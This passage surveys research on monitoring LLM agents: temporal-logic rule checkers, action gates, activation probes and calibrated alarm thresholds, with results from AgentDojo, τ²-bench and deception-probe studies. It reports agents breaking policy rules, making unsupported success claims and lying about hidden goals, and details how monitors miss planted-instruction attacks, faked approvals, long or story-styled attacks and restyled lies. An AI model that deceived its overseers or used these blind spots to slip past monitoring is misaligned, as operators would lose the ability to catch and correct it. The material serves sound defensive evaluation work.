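Take the rule "no payment unless approval came earlier". Engineers usually write such rules in linear temporal logic, which adds a few operators for time to ordinary logic. This rule needs two of them. **G** means "at every point in the log", and **O** means "at this point or an earlier one":

$$\mathbf{G}\,(\text{pay}\rightarrow\mathbf{O}\,\text{approve})$$

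The monitor only has to store whether an approval has occurred yet. Suppose an agent produces this log:

| Event | Approval so far? | Does the rule hold here? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent reads a €400 invoice from Acme | no | yes (no payment) |
| 2. Agent asks the user whether to pay Acme | no | yes (no payment) |
| 3. User approves the payment to Acme | yes | yes (no payment) |
| 4. Agent pays Acme €400 | yes | yes |
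| 5. Agent pays Birch €900 | yes | yes |

The log satisfies the rule, although nobody approved a payment to Birch. Leucker and Schallhart use three verdicts: true if the rule will hold however the run continues, false if no continuation can satisfy it, and inconclusive otherwise. Here the verdict is inconclusive after events 1 and 2 and becomes true at event 3, because a single approval covers every later payment. If the agent had paid Acme before event 3, the verdict would have become false and stayed false, even if an approval came later.

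A better rule ties each approval to a payee *p*:

$$\mathbf{G}\,\forall p\,\bigl(\text{pay}(p)\rightarrow\mathbf{O}\,\text{approve}(p)\bigr)$$

The new rule requires first-order temporal logic, which can refer to the data in an event. The monitor now has to store a list of approved payees. Event 5 violates this rule. But the rule would still allow a payment of €4,000 to Acme, or ten payments of €400, so a careful author would also include the amount and let each approval count only once.

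### What the verdict depends on

The verdict is exact about whether the logged events satisfy the rule. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, wrote five rules of this shape, each requiring approval before one type of risky action, such as a payment or a deletion. They applied the rules to STAC, a collection of 483 recorded attacks made up of tool calls that look innocent individually. Four programs flagged the same 347 attacks. One has a computer-checked proof of its algorithm, and another uses an entirely different method. But all four read the same list of events, so their agreement doesn't show that the list was correct.

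In one of the attacks they missed, the agent searched a database, read from it, called a tool named "confirm_for_deletion" and then deleted something. The rule requiring approval before a deletion should have stopped this, but the monitor counted the agent's own tool call as approval only because the tool's name contains "confirm".

Other harm leaves no pattern in the sequence of actions. R-Judge is a collection of agent records that includes many cases of leaked private information, misinformation and unsafe advice. The five rules flagged 23.6% of its unsafe records and 16.3% of its safe ones.

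Logs can also be incomplete. Kekatos and colleagues examined 6,899 runs of AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in emails and other material that an agent reads. None of the runs contains an approval, because the user sends only one message, at the start. A rule against payment without approval therefore flags every payment. The five rules flagged 70.1% of successful attacks but also 29.3% of harmless runs. On the banking tasks, they flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of harmless runs. Kekatos and colleagues note that a list of keywords would have given the same verdicts.

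This problem comes from the recordings, and a different set-up can fix it. In τ-bench, a benchmark whose agents must ask customers for permission before changing anything, the customer's permission appears before the change in 52.5% of 1,980 runs. AgentDojo's logs don't record approval, so Kekatos and colleagues instead checked whether the payee had appeared earlier in the account data. On the banking tasks, this cut the payment rule's false positive rate from 44% to 24%, but it also cut the detection rate from 79% to 70%. The false positive rates are based on only 25 harmless runs. An attacker may also have written part of the history that such a rule relies on.

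In *SoK*, a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026) list incomplete logging as the characteristic way runtime verdicts fail. The verdict is correct for the log but wrong about what happened. When payments require approval, for example, a monitor raises a false alarm if the log omits an approval, and misses a violation if the log omits an unapproved payment.

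Someone also has to turn raw records into events such as approve(Acme). The AgentDojo study did this with keywords in tool names. Compared with hand-made labels for 54 tools, the keywords found 84% of the correct labels, and 90% of the labels they assigned were correct. An early version treated "ack" as a sign of approval, which also matched the names of unrelated Slack tools. Fixing this and a similar error raised detection from 61.6% to 70.1%.

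Keyword matching works poorly on a reply like "fine, but only the first one", so developers may use a language model to extract the events, or even to write the rules from a policy document. Ferrando warns that these models misread context and give no formal guarantee. The *SoK* survey calls the result of a mistranslated requirement a "confidently wrong certificate" and considers it worse than no certificate, because it passes scrutiny that a bare prediction would fail. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends that engineers check that model-written rules are consistent, trace each one to a requirement, and compare them with the system's observed behaviour.

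### Why a rate needs a richer language

An operator might want to write the previous section's limit on false alarms as a rule, such as "over the last 24 hours, at most 1% of harmless requests raised an alarm". Basic temporal logic cannot directly express this rule because its formulas state whether events happened and in what order, but contain no arithmetic.

For a short window of fixed length, an author could list the cases. To say "at most five alarms in the last 100 requests", the formula would have to exclude every way of placing six alarms among 100 requests, which is about 1.2 billion cases if each is listed separately. Cleverer encodings are much shorter, but they can't express a 24-hour window, because the number of requests in it varies and basic temporal logic has no clock.

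Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues (2015) solved this in *Monitoring of temporal first-order properties with aggregations* by adding database-style operators, such as counts, to a temporal logic with time limits. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues used such a count in a rule that allows at most two operations of a device within six hours. When a test log had operations at hours 0, 2 and 5, the monitor flagged the third.

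Faymonville, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2017), in *Real-time Stream-based Monitoring*, instead treat a log as streams of values on which a monitor can do calculations. A day can contain any number of requests, so storing them all could take unlimited memory. Their language, RTLola, divides the window into intervals and keeps only a summary of each. With hourly updates, the 24-hour rule needs just 24 pairs of counts:

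$$\frac{a_1+a_2+\dots+a_{24}}{h_1+h_2+\dots+h_{24}}\le 0.01$$

Here *aᵢ* is the number of false alarms in hour *i* and *hᵢ* is the number of harmless requests. The calculation is exact, but someone has to determine which requests were harmless.

### Several checks on the same 456 runs

Rule checking is one of several ways to judge an agent's run. Huang (2026), in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, applied a series of methods to the same recordings to find out what each adds. The recordings come from τ²-bench, where an agent helps simulated customers of a telephone company, and cover 114 tasks with four runs each. The agent was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, so the failure rates are weak evidence about current models.

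| Method | What it reads | Runs flagged so far | What it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | final state and required actions | 231 | how the agent got there |
| Rule checker | the complete log | 391 | unlisted requirements, and what the agent based its decisions on |
| Support check | what the agent has read and written so far | 401 | whether a well-supported action is allowed or correct |
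| Early-warning monitor | the run so far | 407 | any kind of failure absent from its training labels |
| Gate | a proposed action and the history before it | 407 | actions the agent should have taken, and what it does after a refusal |

The rule checker used 20 rules from the company's policy, which people had reviewed. One of them forbids the agent to restore a phone line after a record has shown that its contract has ended:

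$$\mathbf{G}\,\forall \ell\,\bigl(\text{ended}(\ell)\rightarrow\mathbf{G}\,\neg\text{restore}(\ell)\bigr)$$

Here ℓ is a phone line and ¬ means "not". In one run, the agent saw that a line's contract had ended, restored the line after the overdue bill was paid, and transferred the customer to a human. The run got full marks because the benchmark required only the transfer. The rule applied in 32 runs. The agent broke it in 30 of them, and the benchmark passed 22 of those 30.

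An agent can also follow the rules and still act against its own information. In another run, the agent twice read that a customer had used 8.7 of 15 gigabytes and told the customer there was plenty left. It then sold the customer another gigabyte for two dollars. The agent had checked usage before the top-up, as the policy requires. The support check flagged the run because an action's premises must still be true, and the agent had found that the data was not used up. Huang implemented a simplified version with two fixed tests, one for top-ups and one for claims to have fixed a fault. It flagged 117 runs, 71 of which had passed the benchmark. All but five contained a claim of success that the agent's own diagnostics didn't support.

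The early-warning monitor was a simple text classifier that Huang trained to predict benchmark failures from the start of a run. It detected 161 of the 231 failures but none of the 30 forbidden restorations. After retraining on those restorations, it detected 22 of them, though 42 of its 64 alarms were false. Its agreement with the benchmark is not independent confirmation, because it was trained on the benchmark's labels. The six runs it added to the total are also weak evidence of failure, because they passed the benchmark and are therefore false alarms by those labels.

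A gate checks actions before the agent carries them out and refuses any that would break a rule. When Huang replayed the recordings, the gate rejected all 30 forbidden restorations. It flagged no new runs, but it supports the stronger claim that the agent cannot restore a line after a record of an ended contract, provided that every such action goes through the gate and the gate has the full history. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) makes the general argument that if a log satisfies the rules and the system permits only actions that keep it that way, the log still satisfies them after each new action. If the model fails to propose a permitted action after a set number of attempts, the system returns an error.

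This guarantee applies only to the system with the gate. Huang lists 30 violations of the same rule on the system without it. The guarantee also refers to the contract's recorded end, which may be wrong. Gates can't enforce some rules at all. For instance, refusing actions can't make an agent run a diagnostic after a repair.

### The 49 runs without a flag

None of the methods flagged the remaining 49 runs. Huang warns against treating them as compliant, because each method detects only the failures it targets. For example, Huang's count of flagged runs leaves out a listed formatting rule against combining text and a tool call in one message. The agent broke that rule in 452 of the 456 runs, including at least 45 of the 49 unflagged ones. Breaking this rule hardly matters to a customer, but a violation of a serious requirement that nobody had listed would also go unnoticed.

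Seven rules had no violations at all, which is also limited evidence. The agent never made more than one tool call per message, for example. Four runs of the same task aren't independent, so Huang counted 114 tasks rather than 456 runs. By the same reasoning that gave the minimum number of calibration cases, the violation rate could still be as high as

$$1-0.05^{1/114}\approx 2.6\%$$

at 95% confidence. Even this figure wouldn't carry over to a live service whose customers bring different problems.

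Better benchmark results wouldn't settle the matter either. If *V* means that a run breaks a rule and *F* that it fails the benchmark, then

$$\Pr(V)\le\Pr(F)+\Pr(V\text{ and not }F)$$

In these recordings, 160 runs (35%) passed the benchmark but broke at least one of the other 19 rules. A developer who measures only benchmark failures would miss these violations.

Some failures would get past all five methods. For example, other agents could mislead an agent by giving it only selected true facts. The agent could still follow every rule, and its actions would pass the support check because they rested on sound premises. To detect this, someone would first have to write a requirement about where the evidence comes from and what it omits. Huang recommends independently auditing unflagged runs and using tools to search for unwritten requirements, but neither can guarantee that no unwritten requirements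 remain.

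## Held-out tests of alarm policies

Written rules miss harm that leaves no pattern in an agent's actions, so operators also use monitors that score text or activations. Researchers usually report such a monitor's AUROC on held-out data. McKenzie and colleagues, for example, report a mean test-set AUROC above 0.91 for their high-stakes probes.

Those test sets are probably easier than live traffic. GPT-4o rated the stakes of each case from 1 to 10, along with its own confidence, and the researchers discarded cases with middling ratings or low confidence. The probe could also misclassify clearly harmless prompts. It classified a question about fetching a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but as low-stakes when the researchers removed the word "emergency".

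The best of these probes detected only 43% of high-stakes cases at a 1% false positive rate, partly because some harmless cases also had high scores.

### How a high AUROC can hide missed cases

Let *D*(*f*) be the detection rate at the threshold that gives a false positive rate of *f*. The AUROC is the average of *D* over all false positive rates from 0 to 1:

$$\text{AUROC}=\int_0^1 D(f)\,df$$

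An operator who accepts at most 1% false alarms can use only the first hundredth of that range. Since *D* never falls as *f* rises, a monitor that detects a share *d* of harmful cases at a false positive rate of *f* satisfies

$$\text{AUROC}\le f\,d+(1-f)=1-f(1-d)$$

A monitor that detects nothing at a 1% false positive rate can therefore have an AUROC as high as 0.99.

Some real probes have a high AUROC but miss many cases at low false positive rates. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used probes to detect misleading reports by agents, such as a claim to have deleted emails that are still there. The AUROC was 0.979, but the probes detected 56.8% of misleading reports at a 2% false positive rate and only 18.9% at 1%.

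He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, therefore also report log-space AUROC, which averages the detection rate over false positive rates from 0.1% to 10% and gives each tenfold step equal weight:

$$\frac{1}{\ln 100}\int_{0.001}^{0.1}\frac{D(f)}{f}\,df$$

Random guessing scores about 2% on this measure. On the high-stakes test sets, their probe for Llama-3.1-8B had an average ordinary AUROC of 95.7%. Its log-space AUROC ranged from 25% on a collection of red-teaming prompts to 91% on doctor–patient dialogues. (The dialogue set has only 86 cases, about half of them harmless, so a single false alarm already means a rate above 2%.)

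Detection at a fixed false positive rate is a better guide than AUROC, but it doesn't test an alarm policy. He et al., for instance, set their 1% threshold on the harmless test cases, whereas an operator has to set it beforehand on other data.

### What Gao fixed before the test

Gao audited monitors under that condition. The audit starts with eight declarations, which together define what a result is about. For AgentDojo, the benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in material an agent reads, they were as follows:

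| Field | What it fixes | Choice for AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|
| Target | what the monitor predicts | whether the agent carries out the planted instruction |
| Observability | what a rival monitor may read | the visible history up to the planted text |
| Identity | which cases must stay together when the data is split | cases with the same user task |
| Timing | when the monitor takes its reading | the first model call after the agent receives the planted text |
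| Unit | what counts as one alarm | one attack case, attempted ten times |
| Comparator | which monitor the probe has to beat | word statistics, tool details and three forecasts by a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model |
| Calibration | where the threshold comes from | separate cases, at 95% confidence |
| Cost | what the monitor and its alarms cost | false alarms and detections only, with no cost of review |

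Changing any of these changes the claim. For example, a probe that predicts well across single attempts may still fail a test on groups of ten attempts.

Gao then distinguishes three claims that require increasingly strong evidence. The weakest, that the information is present in the activations, requires a probe that ranks new cases well. The claim that activations add predictive value also requires a gain over the comparator at the same moment, with a confidence interval above zero. The strongest, that an alarm policy is valid, requires a threshold fixed on independent data, a false positive rate within the limit on the test, enough harmful test cases, and a detection rate that reaches a minimum set beforehand. Gao set this minimum at 80% and describes it as a project rule, not a universal standard.

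A high AUROC may not show that a probe detects what it was built to detect. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, tested a probe for malicious instructions planted in the material shown to a computer-operating agent. The probe's AUROC was 0.998 against clean material but 0.489, about chance, against a scrambled control. It gave high scores to both the malicious instructions and the scrambled control, so it had probably learned to detect any added material.

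Gao's procedure aims to stop a researcher from adjusting the monitor after seeing the results:

1. Declare the eight fields and the rule for accepting a claim.
2. Split the data so that related cases stay together, and train the monitors on the training part only.
3. Freeze the monitors. On the calibration part, record the highest harmless score in each unit and choose the lowest threshold that the limit allows at 95% confidence.
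4. If no threshold qualifies, raise no alarms and report that the policy abstained.
5. Freeze the threshold, run the test once, keep failed runs in the record, and report false alarms and detections per unit.

A program then assigns the strongest claim that the frozen evidence supports. It cannot retrain a monitor or search for a better threshold, and it assigns a weaker claim when evidence is missing.

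### Results in four settings

Gao applied this to four prediction tasks:

- **High-stakes requests.** The monitor predicts whether a request is high-stakes. The data comes from McKenzie and colleagues, apparently from their medical notes, since Gao groups the cases by medical specialty.
- **Refusals.** The monitor predicts whether Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, will refuse a request, before the model writes anything.
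- **Planted instructions.** This is the AgentDojo test, with Qwen2.5-7B as the agent.
- **Web tasks.** In ST-WebAgentBench, an agent works through a browser in SuiteCRM, a program for managing customer records. The monitor predicts before each action whether the task will fail.

Gao planned only the AgentDojo and web tests fully in advance, having already seen earlier results for the high-stakes and refusal benchmarks.

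Each setting has a text monitor, a probe, and a combination of the two. The table gives detection rates at false-alarm limits of 5% and 10%, with the false positive rate that each threshold produced on the test in brackets.

| Setting | Monitor | AUROC | Detected, 5% limit | Detected, 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests | text | 0.940 | 37.8% (0.3%) | 66.6% (5.0%) |
| | activations | 0.945 | 50.0% (1.0%) | 64.6% (2.0%) |
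| | both | 0.957 | 64.2% (0.7%) | 74.2% (2.3%) |
| Refusals | text | 0.899 | 61.3% (4.7%) | 74.1% (11.8%) |
| | activations | 0.934 | 71.9% (1.8%) | 77.8% (8.7%) |
| | both | 0.935 | 71.9% (2.4%) | 78.2% (9.1%) |
| Planted instructions | text | 0.786 | 5.3% (2.7%) | 57.9% (20.0%) |
| | activations | 0.803 | 5.3% (0%) | 52.6% (18.7%) |
| | both | 0.799 | 2.6% (0%) | 57.9% (20.0%) |
| Web tasks | text | 0.850 | no threshold | no threshold |
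| | activations | 0.874 | no threshold | no threshold |
| | both | 0.871 | no threshold | no threshold |

Every AUROC in the table is well above chance, but no monitor reached 80% detection at either limit. Gao's program concluded that activations add predictive value for high-stakes requests and refusals. For planted instructions and web tasks, it concluded only that the information is present.

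No setting could have supported the claim of a valid alarm policy, however well the monitors performed. For the high-stakes and refusal tests, Gao had not set a minimum number of test cases in advance, although the program requires one. The AgentDojo test had 38 cases with a harmful attempt, two short of its minimum, and the web test had 28 harmless task templates, one short of its minimum. The detection and false-alarm rates are therefore more informative than the verdicts.

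### Too few calibration cases

The web test shows the simplest kind of failure, which is too little independent data. Its 173 runs produced 2,237 scored moments, but many of the runs were variants of the same task. The calibration part contained only 23 independent harmless templates, and a 10% limit needs 29. The monitor therefore raised no alarms, and Gao reports this as an abstention, not as a false positive rate of zero.

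Even when a threshold can be set, too few calibration cases can make it stricter than necessary. The high-stakes setting had 69 harmless calibration cases, so the 5% limit allowed only the highest harmless score as a threshold. With that threshold, the combined monitor's 64% detection rate on the test came with a false positive rate of 0.7%, far below what the operator was willing to accept.

At the 10% limit, the same monitor had a false-alarm rate of 2.3% and a detection rate of 74%. With several hundred more calibration cases, the 5% limit would probably have allowed a threshold at least as low as the one used at 10%, so the monitor is better than its 64% detection rate at the 5% limit would imply.

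### Harmless cases among the highest scores

Even with more calibration data, the refusal monitor would still have missed many refusals at the 5% limit. Its 372 harmless calibration cases were enough to set a reasonably precise threshold. When Gao tried the activation probe with an ordinary 5% threshold that had no confidence margin, it still detected only 75% of refusals. The remaining refusals scored no higher than some requests that the model answered.

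At the 10% limit, the shortage of data mattered more. Without the confidence margin, the probe detected 81%, just above the target, but its false positive rate was 11.4%.

Separation was far worse for planted instructions. At the 5% limit, the activation probe detected two of the 38 cases that contained a harmful attempt. A second probe, which averaged activations over the whole request, had an AUROC of 0.922 and detected none of them. These two figures measure different things, since the AUROC compares single attempts and the detection rate counts cases of up to ten attempts. If *S* is an attempt's score, Gao gives each case two values:

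$$Z^-=\max_{\text{harmless attempts}}S,\qquad Z^+=\max_{\text{harmful attempts}}S$$

A case counts as a false alarm if *Z*⁻ is above the threshold and as a detection if *Z*⁺ is above it. In 31 of the 82 cases, the agent obeyed the planted instruction on some attempts but not on others, so these cases count towards both rates.

Every extra harmless attempt is another chance of a high score, which pushes the threshold up. When Gao recalculated the text monitor's results using a single attempt per case and a new threshold, its detection rate at the 5% limit rose from 5% to 36%. The higher figure is very rough because it represents five cases out of 14. The combined monitor's detection rate at the 10% limit ranged from 0% to 96%, depending on which of the ten attempts was used. An operator whose agent never retries a task therefore can't use the ten-attempt result, or any one of the single-attempt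 results, to estimate live performance.

Developers can improve separation by changing how they train a probe. Gao trained a refusal monitor to rank well only at false positive rates below 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but detection at the 10% limit rose from 78% to 81%, with fewer false alarms. Choosing between the two by AUROC would have meant picking the worse alarm. However, Gao had already seen the test results, and a similar attempt aimed at the 5% limit reduced detection from 72% to 57%.

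He et al. investigated why the harmless cases scored high. In their data, probes for weapons-related requests often reacted to a few technical words in harmless expert discussions. They trained a probe on the average of its eight most suspicious passages, so that one alarming phrase was not enough to produce a high score. They also penalised uneven scores within harmless conversations. Detection at a 1% false positive rate improved by about 36% over earlier probes that work while the model is writing, although those probes already had an AUROC of 97.4%. Long harmless conversations full of technical terms still caused false alarms.

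### A threshold that did not carry over

The AgentDojo test had 100 harmless calibration cases, enough for a finite threshold at both limits. At the 10% limit, the threshold was the fifth-highest harmless score, and the certified upper bound on its false positive rate was 8.9%. On the test, the activation probe raised a false alarm in 14 of 75 cases, or 18.7%. The text and combined monitors each raised one in 15 cases, or 20%.

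If the calibration and test cases came from the same distribution, about four false alarms would be typical. Gao calculates that the probability of 14 or more would then be only 0.17%, even after allowing for uncertainty in the threshold. This calculation assumes that the cases are independent, but AgentDojo pairs each user task with several attacks, and cases with the same user task may produce similar scores. That dependence would make a large gap less surprising, but it would also undermine the certificate, which assumes independence too.

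The mismatch probably arose partly because Gao put different user tasks in the calibration and test parts. Operators face the same situation whenever users bring new tasks. The model, probe and threshold were identical in both parts, so freezing them does not protect against a change in what users ask for.

An overall false positive rate can also hide a much higher rate in one group. At the 5% limit, both of the text monitor's false alarms came from tasks in the messaging program Slack. Its false positive rate was 14.3% on those tasks and 2.7% overall. All its detections at that limit also came from Slack tasks, so the test did not show that the monitor offers protection elsewhere. Two false alarms are only a warning sign, but an operator who serves distinct groups of users would want a separate limit for each group and enough calibration cases to support it.

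### Where activations improved detection

The clearest gains were at the 5% limit, where adding activations to the text monitor raised detection by 26 percentage points for high-stakes requests (95% confidence interval 15 to 43) and 11 points for refusals (8 to 14). At the 10% limit, detection rose by 4 points for refusals and 8 points for high-stakes requests, but the high-stakes result was compatible with no improvement.

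The refusal result is the stronger of the two, although its gain is smaller. The text monitor for high-stakes requests used only word statistics, which are easy to beat, while the text monitor for refusals also used the three forecasts by the larger Qwen model. Gao found that 207 of the 969 test requests in the refusal task also appeared in the training data, but the gain at the 5% limit was still 8 points on the other 762.

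Activations added nothing to the text monitor for planted instructions. Gao had some evidence of this before running the frozen test, because the combined monitor ranked the training cases slightly worse than text alone in cross-validation. In the frozen test, the text and combined monitors flagged the same harmful cases at the 10% limit.

These gains don't show that a probe is a better use of compute than a text monitor, because Gao did not give the two equal compute. A text monitor that does not benefit from activations may also need far more compute to run. Capturing the activations added no measurable delay to a single request and 0.067% when the model processed eight requests at once.

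### Small models, few cases and unmeasured costs

Both tests that Gao planned in advance used one layer of one small model. AgentDojo covered one type of attack in four groups of tasks, and nobody in any setting tried to fool the monitor. Gao warns that the four settings are not a random sample, so they can't show how often probes fail in general.

Larger models and more training data can give much better results. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes on 163,016 transcripts, half of which contain a statement that contradicts the model's context or knowledge. They tested the probes on agents with secret instructions to carry out a harmful side task. After each action, they inserted a question, such as whether the agent had done anything the user did not ask for, and compared the probes' scores for the answers "Yes" and "No".

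On Qwen3.5-397B, the best probe had an AUROC of 98.7%, compared with 97.7% for the strongest text monitor, and the probes also had a higher detection rate at a 1% false positive rate. The text monitors saw only the agent's actions and not its chain of thought, so a stronger text monitor might have closed the gap. The choice of question also mattered, because on longer tasks the researchers had to ask specifically about a hidden side task to avoid false alarms. An operator would not know in advance what to ask about.

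Another of their tests bears on whether a threshold carries over. Two specially trained models both denied having the same hidden goal, and only one of them was lying. With a threshold set on data like the training examples, the probe flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials. The transcripts had the same structure, so a text monitor had almost nothing to go on. (The argument that text already contains everything in the activations applies to one fixed model, and here there were two.)

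An alarm must also come early enough for someone to act on it. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors that read an agent's log and predict failure. With thresholds set in advance for 10% false alarms, its monitor detected between 56% and 93% of failed runs, depending on the benchmark. Some simpler monitors detected 81% to 100% on three of the four benchmarks, but their alarms came just before the run ended.

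Gao did not measure how long reviewers would spend on alarms, or what would be lost by stopping a harmless task. These drawbacks can outweigh the benefit of a good prediction. Gao cites a study in which a failure predictor with an AUROC of 0.94 made agents less successful once its predictions triggered interventions.

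## Tests under changed conditions

In Gao's AgentDojo test, new user tasks alone raised false alarms to about twice their limit. A deployed monitor also receives longer inputs and unfamiliar writing styles, and the developer may replace the model whose activations it reads. Researchers can study such changes in advance by building a monitor, freezing it, and then altering the inputs or the model.

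### Long inputs in the Gemini probe study

Kramár and colleagues tested their probes for cyber misuse on nine kinds of data. Only two of these, ordinary short requests and short attacks, were also in both the training and the validation data:

| Data | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short requests | yes | yes | yes |
| Short harmless security questions | yes | no | yes |
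| Harmless security conversations over several turns | yes | no | yes |
| Ordinary long inputs | no | no | yes |
| Short attacks | yes | yes | yes |
| Attacks that build up over several turns | yes | no | yes |
| Long inputs that contain an attack | no | no | yes |
| Short attacks combined with known jailbreaks | no | no | yes |
| Short attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote as stories | no | no | yes |

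No prompt appears in more than one column. Even the ordinary short requests differ, because those used for training came from one Google product and the rest came from another. The validation set had no coding requests, while the test set had only coding requests. The researchers therefore chose each threshold on data unlike the test data, just as an operator has to choose thresholds on data unlike what the deployed model will receive.

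Each long input consisted of a request surrounded by code from public repositories. The ordinary inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the harmful inputs, the attack came at the start, at the end, or just before the last repository.

A probe that averages over all tokens almost always misses a short harmful passage in such inputs, because averaging dilutes it, as the earlier toy example showed. A 50-token passage makes up 10% of a 500-token request but 0.006% of a 900,000-token one. In the longer request, its effect on the average is far smaller than the ordinary variation between harmless inputs. The mean linear probe missed 13.69% of short attacks and 99.13% of long ones.

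An attention probe computes a weighted average, and it learns from the training data which tokens deserve more weight. This helps less than one might expect. Suppose each harmful token gets 20 times the weight of a harmless one. The 50 harmful tokens then have 69% of the total weight in the 500-token request, but 0.1% in the 900,000-token input. Weights that work well on short training examples can therefore fail on long inputs, and the attention probe missed 87.88% of the long attacks. (The paper also describes this design as prone to false alarms on long inputs. In its results, the design raised none there.)

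The design that Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments takes the weighted average over a window of ten tokens, slides the window along the input, and uses the highest average:

$$s=\max_t\frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t}\alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t}\alpha_j}$$

Here *v*ⱼ measures how harmful token *j* looks and αⱼ is its weight. The probe computes both from the token's activations. With a window of three tokens, values of −1, 4 and 3 and weights in the ratio 1 : 3 : 1 would give (−1 + 12 + 3)/5, or 2.8. Hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens outside the window do not change that average. This probe missed 3.03% of the long attacks, although it was trained only on short inputs.

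Taking a maximum has a cost, because every extra window in a harmless input is another chance of a high score. The selected probe's false positive rate was 1.23% on ordinary long inputs, compared with 0.7% on short ones. Some other designs were much worse:

| Monitor | False alarms on ordinary long inputs | Missed long attacks | Missed attacks over several turns | Missed attacks written as stories |
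|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 0.5% | 99.13% | 63.32% | 47.56% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 13.55% | 1.73% | 5.41% | 14.15% |
| Attention probe | 0.0% | 87.88% | 35.91% | 43.39% |
| Attention probe, trained on long inputs | 1.17% | 1.34% | 29.34% | 35.50% |
| Selected probe | 1.23% | 3.03% | 26.25% | 42.46% |
| Sum of 20 single-token maxima | 82.14% | 0.0% | 20.85% | 38.52% |
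| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the text | 0.7% | 6.06% | 13.51% | 20.65% |

Training an attention probe on long inputs worked about as well as the new design, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short inputs because the activations for long inputs don't fit in the processors' memory.

The new design solved the problem of length but little else. It still missed a quarter of the attacks that built up over several turns and more than 40% of those written as stories. Kramár and colleagues found no method that was best under every condition, and they don't expect their techniques to stop attackers who adapt to the monitor.

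A single summary figure would have hidden most of this. The attention probe scored 3.53% and the selected probe 2.64% on the weighted error that the researchers also used to choose thresholds. These scores differ by less than one percentage point, yet one of the probes misses nearly nine in ten long attacks. An operator who wants to know how well a monitor works under changed conditions needs separate error rates for each condition.

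The large differences between designs are fairly reliable. The researchers trained each probe from 100 random starting points, kept the version with the lowest validation error, and used resampling to estimate how often one design would beat another. The selected design beat both linear probes every time and the attention probe more than 99.6% of the time. It tied with a design found by AlphaEvolve, Google's program-writing system, winning 51% of the time. The researchers chose this design after seeing test results, so its 3.03% miss rate may be slightly too low.

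The selected probe is also the first stage of the cascade described earlier, which did better than either monitor alone by passing about 8% of cases to a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Flash alone had a weighted error of 2.04%, lower than the probe's. The cascade's error rose again when it passed on more than the best share of cases. A cascade that used about a fiftieth of Flash's compute had a lower test error than Flash alone.

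However, most of the error bars overlap, so the order of the methods could easily change with new data. The researchers also found the best share by varying the thresholds and plotting the test error. They consider this harmless because they varied only one parameter, but an operator couldn't know the best share beforehand. The saving in compute is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

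### New writing styles and new kinds of lies

Research on deception probes shows that a change a human reader would barely notice can defeat a monitor. Early results were strong. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, a probe for Llama-3.3-70B detected 95% to 99% of deceptive responses, with its threshold set to give 1% false positives on ordinary chats.

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) tests whether such results hold when the style of the text changes. The experiments used Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The models answered factual questions under instructions to be honest or to lie, and linear probes classified the answers as honest or deceptive. The AUROC was at least 0.998 for every model size on neutral text, but it collapsed when the style changed.

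*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Paper Notes' summary of the study, lists the eight styles, which include pirate talk, slang, Shakespearean English and formal academic prose. It reports an average AUROC across these styles of 0.759 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.485, no better than guessing, for the 27-billion-parameter model.

The study attributes the difference between those two figures to the training data rather than to probes becoming more fragile as models grow. When the training set included four of the styles, the average AUROC on the other four was 0.979 for the smaller model and 0.983 for the larger one.

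This is probably because the signal consists of many weak features, some of which depend on style. A probe using only the strongest direction in the activations had an AUROC between 0.61 and 0.80, but five directions were enough to exceed 0.90. A probe trained only on neutral text can rely on features that disappear in pirate talk, while varied training data makes it rely on features that persist when the style changes.

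This recovery is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about lies that a model tells without being told to. The models were instructed to lie, so the probe may have detected the instruction rather than the lying. According to Paper Notes, the models answered correctly in 29% to 41% of the cases labelled deceptive. The results are also AUROCs, which do not test a particular threshold, so a threshold chosen on neutral text could still be wrong for other styles.

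New kinds of lies seem to make detection harder than new styles do. Researchers at Anthropic elicited lies from open models in 12 settings and trained the same models to judge whether they had lied. Training raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie used in training. On types left out of training, the AUROC was about 0.70 to 0.75, and larger models without this training often did better.

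In *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* (2026), the instructions used to produce honest and deceptive training examples accounted for 70.6% of the variation in probe performance. The paper recommends specialised probes for particular threats instead of a universal deception detector. An operator who follows this advice gets a better monitor for the chosen threat but can't assume that it will detect other threats.

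### Probes that go stale

A probe can also fail when the model changes, even if the inputs stay the same. The probe's weights are fitted to particular directions in one model's activations, and further training of the model can move those directions.

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on two open models with about 2 and 7 billion parameters, froze the probes, and applied up to twelve updates to each model. Some updates were quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. The others were fine-tuning, which trains the model further on a narrow set of examples. Duan fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

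Quantization did little harm, with AUROC falling by 0.05 or more in 1.9% of cases. It fell that much in 43% of cases after LoRA fine-tuning, and in 54% when Duan fine-tuned a model that was already quantized. It made no difference whether the LoRA weights were kept separate or merged into the model.

The damage also depended on what the probe was meant to detect. These are median changes across all the updates:

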